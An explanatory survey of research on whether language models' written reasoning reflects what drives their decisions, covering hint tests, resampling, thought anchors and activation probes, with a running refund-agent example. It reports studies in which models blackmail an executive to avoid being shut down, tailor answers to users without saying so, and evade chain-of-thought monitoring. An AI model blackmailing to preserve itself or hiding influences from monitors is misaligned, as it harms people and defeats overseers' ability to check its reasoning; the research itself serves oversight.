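Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared cues from these two sources using 15 downloadable models. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Evidence of the user's leanings, for example that the user was conservative, appeared in identical words either in the user's message or in a tool result.

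Among answers that favoured the user's side, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's views alone didn't count. In all 15 models, the rate was lower when the evidence came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it received a summary.

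Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences. The cues pointed to two opposing sides equally often, so a model that ignored them but took a side would match the cue about half the time. The observed rate was between 43 and 58 percent. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. Even so, a model that doesn't mention a cue may not have followed it.

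Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. The gap between tool results and user messages in how often matches went unacknowledged narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged matches became more common for user messages. The gap suggests that a note about the customer in the kettle agent's order database may influence a refund and leave less trace in the reasoning than the same note in the customer's message.

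### Inferring the reason from many choices

A planted hint tests whether a model reports one unusual influence, whereas Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied ordinary considerations. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. The drugs, for example, were rated for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to give its choice and the most important attribute on one line, such as "A. Safety."

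Freedman and Toni used 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. They presented each problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and swapping the options, and sampled three answers to each version. They ran GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a setting with more reasoning and one with less or none. These are small models, well behind the strongest of late 2026.

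For each model, setting and subject, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability p of choosing option A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here d_f is A's rating on attribute f minus B's, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1. The weight β_f measures how strongly the model responds to a one-step difference on that attribute, and β₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. Each attribute contributes β_f d_f to the choice, and the inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

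Suppose the weights for drugs are those in the table and β₀ is 0:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | medium | low | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Durability | low | high | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | low | medium | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, so the model chooses drug A with probability 0.71, and the inferred driver is efficacy. If the model answers "A. Safety", the study counts a mismatch.

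The regression predicted choices on the test problems well, but its inferred driver often differed from the attribute that the model named:

| Subject | Choices the regression predicted | Choices that equal weights predicted | Named attribute matched the inferred driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 57.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 69.2% | 61.0% |

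If the choices were pure noise, no formula could predict much more than half of them. When the same problem was repeated with a fresh draw or a different order, the model made the same choice 73 percent of the time, so a prediction based only on the attributes could be right about 84 percent of the time at most. The regression came close to that limit. The choices therefore followed systematic tendencies but were partly random from one answer to the next.

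The named attributes weren't arbitrary either. In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. A model that named attributes at random would name the irrelevant one a quarter of the time. The models named it in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases, and according to the regression, it drove the choice in 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

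The 61.0 percent match rate somewhat understates how well the models reported their reasons. The study defines the driver by the choice the regression predicts, but in about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option. In the example, the model chooses drug B 29 percent of the time. When it does, "B. Durability" would be a sensible report, because durability is the strongest point in B's favour, but the study would count it as a mismatch. If models never name an attribute that counts against their choice, the match rate is 76 percent in the cases where the regression predicted the choice correctly.

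Near-ties account for more of the mismatches. Freedman and Toni repeated the comparison using the driver of the choice the model actually made. The attribute the model named differed from the driver 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11 percent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. If the regression identifies the drivers correctly, a model with full access to its own reasons should rarely name the wrong attribute in those clear cases.

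Another comparison gives a stronger reason to doubt that the models had inside knowledge. Freedman and Toni showed the same options to the same model in a fresh context and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3 percent of the time, so a copy that had made no choice identified the driver as well as the one that had. The models could have produced their reports by judging which attribute ought to matter.

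### Testing the inferred driver by removing it

To check that the inferred drivers affected the choices, Freedman and Toni ran an occlusion test, a form of ablation. They either deleted an attribute or set it to medium for both options. For GPT-5-mini on the drug problems, occluding attributes with larger weights changed more choices. The test was most informative in 314 cases, from three combinations of model and subject, where the model had named one attribute and the regression had inferred another:

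| Change to the problem | Choice changed after occluding the inferred driver | Choice changed after occluding the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Some of these choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27 percent of the time across all the models. The named attributes may therefore have had only a small effect, though the inferred drivers clearly had a larger effect.

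The regression is still only a reconstruction. It assumes that contributions add up, whereas a model might compare efficacy first and consider the other attributes only to break a tie. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas, which predicted choices about equally well (80.5 and 80.6 percent) but gave a different driver from the original formula in about 4 and 7 percent of cases. The weights also summarise thousands of choices, so they can show that efficacy usually matters most to a model, but not whether efficacy decided a particular choice. A retailer that fits such a formula to its refund agent's decisions faces the same limit.

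### Reasons for an action that software drew at random

An action that contradicts the reason stated with it may be evidence that the reason is unfaithful. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports many such contradictions. In its main experiments, twelve copies of a small Llama model acted as security analysts. Each decided whether to escalate or dismiss an alert and gave a one-sentence reason. When the agents could see each other's reasons, the recorded action contradicted the reason from the same output in 27.2 percent of 92,874 decisions.

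The experiment's procedure produced much of this mismatch. The model wrote an answer and a reason, but the software drew the action separately, using the model's temperature-adjusted probabilities for the two options at the point where the answer began. So the model could write "escalate" and give a reason for escalating while the software drew "dismiss".

Suppose the model always writes the likelier answer and gives it a probability of 0.67. The study's sampling temperature of 0.7 raises this to 0.73, so the separately drawn action contradicts the written answer 27 percent of the time. An agent whose reasons always fit its written answers could therefore produce the reported rate. Magistrali and Shani acknowledge that drawing the action separately can cause disagreement, especially when the probabilities are close to even.

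When the action and the reason conflicted, the software discarded the reason. It had the model write a new one for the drawn action in 11.0 percent of all decisions and left the reason blank in 16.2 percent. The new reasons appeared to explain the actions, but a random number had determined each action before the model wrote the reason. The same thing can happen in an ordinary agent that gives its answer first. Once "approve" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a reason for approving, even if "refuse" was nearly as likely just before. A reason that fits the action is therefore weak evidence of what caused it, particularly if the model wrote the reason after the action.

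### When asking for a reason changes the choice

Rerunning the kettle agent and asking it to explain its decision can change the decision, because the request is part of the context. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a guaranteed 3,500. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each question ten times.

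The researchers measured how closely the choices matched those of someone who always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, which here is the gamble, worth 4,000 on average. For most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought the choices closer to this standard, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both requests moved the choices further from the standard. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were generally more stable, and the requests had little effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

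Ge and colleagues tested variations on only three pairs of gambles and didn't separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. If a model writes its choice first, the explanation can't affect it, so any change in the choice must come from the instruction to explain. Either way, an approval rate measured with "explain your decision" in the prompt is the agent's propensity to approve in a different context from the original one. Asking a copy of the agent after the recorded action avoids this problem, but the answer is new text about a decision already made.

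### When a task needs the reasoning

The tests so far mostly use decisions that a model can make without writing anything down, such as taking an answer from a hint or choosing between two drugs. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that reasoning text is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it, because the intermediate steps then have to appear in the text. The customer's polite tone could influence the kettle agent without the agent writing anything, but if the agent has to work out how many days have passed since the purchase, it may need to write down the calculation, which an observer can check.

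*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports part of this argument. It compared a model's reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue. With the cue, far fewer reasoning steps affected the answer, even on the 37 questions where the model would have given the same answer anyway. The number hardly changed on the five questions where the model resisted the cue, though five cases are too few to establish a pattern. Hint tests may therefore measure faithfulness in the situations where the written reasoning affects the answer least.

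Freedman and Toni's results also suggest that reasoning beforehand can help. For the two GPT-5 models and Qwen, the match rate between named and inferred attributes was higher in the setting with more reasoning in all nine comparisons. For GPT-5-nano on policies, the rate rose from 55 to 75 percent. Ministral's match rate fell in all three subjects, but its two settings used differently trained versions of the model.

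The chain of thought can also reveal more than the answer the user sees. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Someone who reads only the final answer, or an agent's end-of-task summary, may miss influences that appear in the reasoning.

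For many purposes, the reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well an observer can predict properties of an agent's behaviour from what the agent produces. One such property, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, is whether the agent relied on a particular hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) says that reading the chain of thought has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that changes in training or scale could make this less effective.

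Seeing the chain of thought may help a judge only slightly when the task doesn't require the reasoning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether answers had followed a user's preference, first from the conversation and answer alone and then with the chain of thought as well. With the chain of thought, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than without it when the cue was in the user's message, and there was no detectable gain when the cue came from a tool.

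Chain-of-thought monitoring can also fail on tasks that require reasoning, according to the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

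## Resampling the written reasoning

The kettle agent wrote that a refund was fair because the lid was cracked on arrival. Resampling can test whether that sentence affected the decision. An observer cuts the chain of thought just before the sentence and lets the agent continue a hundred times with fresh random draws, then does the same from just after it. If the agent approves the refund 90 percent of the time when the sentence stays and 60 percent when it writes something else there, the sentence made approval more likely.

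With resampling, the agent rewrites everything after the cut. Deleting only that sentence would be a weaker test, because the rest of the paragraph would still commit the agent to its original decision.

### From tokens to sentences

The method grew out of work on forking tokens. Bigelow and colleagues went through GPT-3.5's answers one token at a time. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations for every token the model had given a probability of at least 5 percent, each continuation beginning with that token. They then calculated how likely each final answer was at that position.

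In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. The continuations then suddenly converged on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Such abrupt changes appeared in 63 percent of the questions that required joining the last letters of several names, but in none of the questions about coin flips.

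Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the reasoning between sentences instead of tokens. They measure a sentence's counterfactual importance in three steps:

1. Sample 100 continuations from just before sentence S, so that the model writes a new sentence T in its place, and 100 from just after S.
2. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S.
3. Compare the final answers in the remaining continuations with the final answers when S stays.

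The formula is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T replaces S, T differs in meaning) ‖ p(answer | S stays) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution as weights. For the kettle agent, with 60 percent approval when something else replaces the sentence and 90 percent when it stays, the importance is

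0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31

using natural logarithms. The result is 0 when the sentence makes no difference. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence favoured approval or refusal.

The second step matters because the agent might replace the sentence with "the damage makes a refund reasonable", and then we couldn't tell what it would do without the idea. To detect such cases, Bogdan and colleagues use a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median of all pairs in their data.

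The test used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect run for each problem, and the runs averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

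Earlier studies often interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to answer at once. This method can understate the importance of plans. The forced answer changes when the model completes a calculation, so the calculation appears to matter most, even though a plan stated much earlier may have made it almost certain that the model would do that calculation.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. In the recorded run, the model was first heading for 20, the result of counting four binary digits for all five, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence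 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

### Ideas that come back

A model often repeats an idea after it has been removed from its reasoning. Suppose the kettle agent approves with probability 0.9 if the argument about the cracked lid appears anywhere in its reasoning, and 0.3 if it never appears. An observer replaces the sentence containing the argument, but the agent makes the same argument later in 80 percent of the continuations. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Replacing the sentence lowers the approval rate by only 12 percentage points, although keeping the argument out of the reasoning entirely would lower it by 60.

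*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how persistently an idea returns, or its resilience. The method resamples from the sentence expressing the idea and looks for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, it resamples from there and looks again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

They also define a stricter measure, importance++. It uses the same formula but keeps only the continuations in which the idea does not appear in the replacement sentence or anywhere after it. In the kettle example, it would compare 0.9 with 0.3.

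### Stated motives in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test whether a model's stated motive affected its action. Their scenario comes from work by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair.

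The researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four downloadable models, including DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function. "My primary goal is survival" and a plan that emphasised survival both counted as self-preservation, while a remark about Kyle's affair counted as identifying leverage.

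All the categories looked roughly equal on the original importance measure, but the stricter measure separated them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had the most influence, while self-preservation statements had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

Under Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two distributions is D, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.001 therefore allows a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points, and 0.003 allows at most 3.9. If there were two equally likely outcomes, two sets of 100 continuations from the same point would have an average divergence of about 0.01 through chance alone. The measured effect of the self-preservation statements is too small to distinguish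 from zero.

Inserting extra self-preservation statements also barely changed the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements look more like justifications than causes.

Their evidence about planning sentences is weaker. Importance++ selects continuations in which the idea happened not to return, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. If the model never writes a plan to threaten Kyle, it has probably settled on a different response. A planning sentence would then score highly even if it only recorded a decision the model had already made. This selection effect tends to exaggerate importance, so it is unlikely to explain the near-zero result for self-preservation.

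### Handwritten and resampled insertions

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by inserting a sentence into the reasoning, for example one that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Some of the inserted sentences were off-policy, meaning that the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. The researchers wrote some of these themselves and took others from different models or from different runs of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

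The off-policy sentences had small and inconsistent effects on the outcome. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Results were similar in a second scenario, where the model could report someone's misconduct, and when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion:

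| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Another run of the same model | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

All four kinds of insertion changed the immediate plan about equally often. The models may have later returned to their original plan after the off-policy edits, which would explain why the final outcomes differed much more.

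Doubts that the model writes itself also tend to concern what it has just written. In one run, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", it turned to warning the board about the risks of the shutdown. In another run, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a factual statement about who could start the wipe, and the model carried on as before. The resampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were relevant to the model's current plan. Inserted sentences still had less effect when the researchers used the model's own token probabilities to help choose them.

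The results also depend on the kind of task. On mathematics problems, the model ignored only 9 percent of the handwritten sentences but 32 percent of the resampled ones. The resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed.

Later work supports the idea that models correct foreign text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, false facts, random characters or unrelated text into correct reasoning by nine downloadable models. The models usually still reached the right answer, although early edits did more damage than late ones. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped them recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though it kept the meaning.

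Models don't seem to need to recognise the tampering to correct it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models usually detected changes only slightly more often than chance, and without the warning they did no better than chance.

Some handwritten edits do have large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Almost every answer included a predictable item, such as Einstein for the scientists. When the researchers inserted a thought that the model should avoid that item, the item's frequency fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason given.

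Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had an agent move through a simple text maze. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct, and made it choose immediately. If the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. At 0.95 or higher, it still switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

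These insertions gave an order or stated a conclusion, while those in the blackmail scenario only raised a concern. Okcu and colleagues also left the agent no time to reconsider. The contrast between handwritten and on-policy edits therefore doesn't always hold, but it does mean that studies that edit reasoning by hand, such as Tamera Lanham and colleagues' in 2023, may underestimate how much the model's own reasoning matters. If an observer inserts "Is this refund really fair?" and the kettle agent still approves the refund, it might have refused had it raised a doubt itself. If the agent obeys an inserted order to refuse, the result shows only that such an order can change its decision.

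### Reasoning written under a hint

The hint tests described earlier show that models can follow a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues used what they call transplant resampling to find where in the reasoning the hint has its effect. They gave the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint made that answer more than 10 percentage points more likely, they chose one run that gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

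They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 completions. They did the same with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end. The hint could therefore influence these answers only through the copied text.

As Macar and colleagues copied more of the reasoning written with the hint into a prompt without it, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually rather than at any one sentence. The model didn't immediately reject the biased reasoning when the hint was gone. With the hint present, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in the reasoning, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and when to backtrack. On this view, the biased reasoning does lead to the answer.

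The experiment lacks an important control. All 40 runs ended in the hinted answer, so their reasoning would probably favour that answer in any prompt. Reasoning from runs that reached the same answer without a hint might produce a similar gradual rise. Researchers would also need to transplant that reasoning to measure the hint's own contribution.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the procedure with the same model and medical questions. They compared a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the answer was correct. In 20 runs of each kind, the model followed the misleading text without mentioning it. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half after 35 percent of the reasoning with the fabricated claim, and after 72 percent with the bare assertion.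 They acknowledge that they too had no matching runs without a cue, so some of the late rise may reflect how models ordinarily settle on an answer.

If the same pattern holds for agents, a false note in the order record saying that the kettle has a known fault would influence the reasoning early, because the agent would use it as evidence. A note saying only that a refund is correct would influence the reasoning nearer the end. Someone who checked only the first half of the reasoning might detect the first note's influence but miss the second's.

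### Bias in screening résumés

Hidden influences can also come from ordinary details such as a name. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a White or Black man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied.

For each combination of résumé and name, they generated 500 runs and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences across runs and calculated each group's effect:

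effect = average of [ p(interview | text including the sentence) − p(interview | text before it) ]

One continuation gives almost no information about the effect of a single sentence, but averaging over many similar sentences gives a usable estimate. Unlike KL divergence, this measure also shows the direction of the effect.

Most effects were small. A sentence such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it distinguished interviewing the candidate from hiring him. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified lowered the chance of an interview, but their detailed results are mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points for one résumé,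 while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about 1 point for four others.

Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, the sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. This figure is based on correlations, not resampling, and may include sentences that only announced a decision. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99 percent of the time, but resampling showed that the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already led to the refusal.

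### When the reasoning matters but the stated motive doesn't

The blackmail result, in which a statement as prominent as "My survival takes precedence" had no measurable effect, seems to conflict with the evidence that reasoning shapes decisions. Okcu and colleagues showed their agent one position in the maze together with reasoning it had written for another position, then made it choose a move. The agent gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made from the position shown only 0.13 to 0.17.

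One answer is that many small effects can add up to a large one. If each of fifty sentences raised the chance of blackmail by 1 percentage point, together they would raise it by 50 points, but each sentence's importance would be only about 0.0002, far too small to detect with 100 continuations.

The motive may also be overdetermined, like an approval supported by both a receipt and a photograph. Removing a statement about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the context. It also leaves any earlier statements about survival, because importance++ removes an idea only from the cut onwards. Inserting another statement adds little because the context already contains the motive.

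The result suggests only that writing down the motive made little difference to whether these models chose blackmail. The threat of being wiped may still have mattered, and testing that would require changing the scenario, for example by removing the planned shutdown from the emails. Macar and colleagues caution that their null result isn't definitive, since the models' internal processing may differ from their written reasoning. None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeated the blackmail experiment.

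### Limits of the method

Resampling can only detect influence on outcomes that vary. If the agent approves every time from every point in its reasoning, each sentence has a measured importance of zero, even if an argument the agent always makes leads to the approval. These experiments used mathematics problems and résumés on which the models' answers varied, so the results may not apply to more settled decisions.

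The filter for meaning can also fail. "The refund is fair" and "the refund is not fair" share most of their words, so a similarity score may treat them as equivalent. The observer would then discard the continuations that show the sentence's effect most clearly. If the filter instead keeps paraphrases of the sentence, they count as cases where it is absent, which makes its effect look smaller. The filter can also leave little data. If 90 of 100 replacements resemble the original sentence, only ten remain for the comparison.

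Sampling noise can create apparent turning points. If two outcomes stay equally likely throughout a run of 144 sentences, and 100 continuations are sampled at each point, the largest rise between neighbouring sentences will typically be about 18 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations per token to separate real turning points from noise. Most of the jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp changes.

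They then developed a way to estimate these curves from fewer samples. Their program looks for abrupt changes and averages neighbouring points between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using about 3.3 times as many continuations without averaging. Combining averaging with wider spacing cut the total amount of sampling to an eighth with only a small loss of accuracy. However, spacing the points 16 or more tokens apart largely missed the forks, and averaging didn't help with the biggest ones. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters.

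Without such savings, resampling takes a lot of compute. Runs in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens and 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence generates roughly 30 million tokens per run. An agent's continuations may also include tool calls, which need a restored copy of the environment each time. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring an agent while it works.

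Resampling also requires access to the full text of the reasoning, which many developers of commercial models hide, and a way to restart the model partway through it. Napa and colleagues note that the public interfaces to leading commercial models don't let customers supply the beginning of the reasoning. All the experiments on reasoning models in this section therefore used downloadable models. A retailer whose refund agent runs on a closed model would need the developer to do the resampling.

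## Reading the decision from the model's activations

The kettle agent's network computes a very large set of numbers, called activations, between reading the receipt and writing its first word about it. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can record these activations. If an observer could use them to predict an approval before the agent had written any reasoning, the observer might be able to trace the decision without hundreds of reruns.

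A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, which the next layer updates. Most of the studies below read the list for the last token before the model starts to write, when it has processed the whole context.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the model from one such list. To build a probe for tool calls, a researcher takes four steps:

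1. Run the model on many requests and record the list, h, at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each request according to whether the model went on to call a tool.
3. Fit a weight for every number in the list, so that p(tool) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h)) is high when the model called a tool and low when it didn't. Here w · h is the weighted sum.
4. Test the formula on new requests.

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

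A probe only finds a correlation. Activation steering tests for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs. The researcher averages the lists from requests that led to a tool call (μ₁) and from those that didn't (μ₀), then adds a multiple of the difference:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the model now calls a tool that it would otherwise have left alone, this direction in the activations can influence the decision.

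### Decisions decoded before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They weren't reasoning models, but they were prompted to reason in writing. A probe used the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the final answer.

| Task | AUROC, lowest to highest of five models |
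|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Written reasoning raised one model's accuracy on that task from 65 to 90 percent, but made little difference to most models on the first two tasks.

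Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe on the models' activations predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's first prediction agreed with its last more than 80 percent of the time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that the decision to call a tool can be read from activations at most layers.

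*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in much larger models by probing the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B during their reasoning. On easy factual questions, the probe could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text could. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked more like real deliberation. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on the easy questions and 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

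A probe may succeed because the request makes the decision obvious. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, anyone could guess that the model won't call it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the closest average. A program that used only the text of the request identified the right tool about as well, and it did better on two of three models when the candidates were ten similar tools. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their probe, so some of its success may reflect how easy the requests were to classify.

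### Reading the odds without the draw

Suppose the kettle agent runs 100 times from exactly the same context and approves in 60 of those runs. Only token sampling is random, so before the first token of reasoning, the agent's activations are the same in all 100 runs, apart from rounding differences. A probe that reads those activations must give every run the same score and can't predict which runs will end in approval. At best, the score equals the agent's probability of approving, 0.6.

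Later activations differ between repeated runs only because the agent has sampled different words, so they contain no information about the sampling noise that isn't also in the text. They do contain information about how this model has processed the text, which a human reader may be unable to work out.

A probe can have a high AUROC even when chance affects many of the decisions. If an agent approves with probability 0.95 in half of its cases and 0.05 in the other half, a probe that reads those probabilities perfectly has an AUROC of 0.95. One decision in twenty still goes the less likely way, and the probe can't predict which. If the approval probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect reading would score only 0.83. The scores above 0.95 therefore show that for most of the benchmark requests, one outcome was already much more likely than the other.

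But an outcome can be predictable before the model has chosen it. If an agent always counts the days since the purchase and always refuses when there are more than 30, its refusal is predictable before it starts counting, even though the count produces the refusal.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks to measure the gap between predicting the odds of an outcome and predicting the outcome of a particular attempt. The outcome they predicted was whether the attempt would succeed, not what the agent would choose. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 over all attempts, but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same task. Monitors that used the early part of an attempt scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.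 Activation probes were also weak early in an attempt but became more predictive later.

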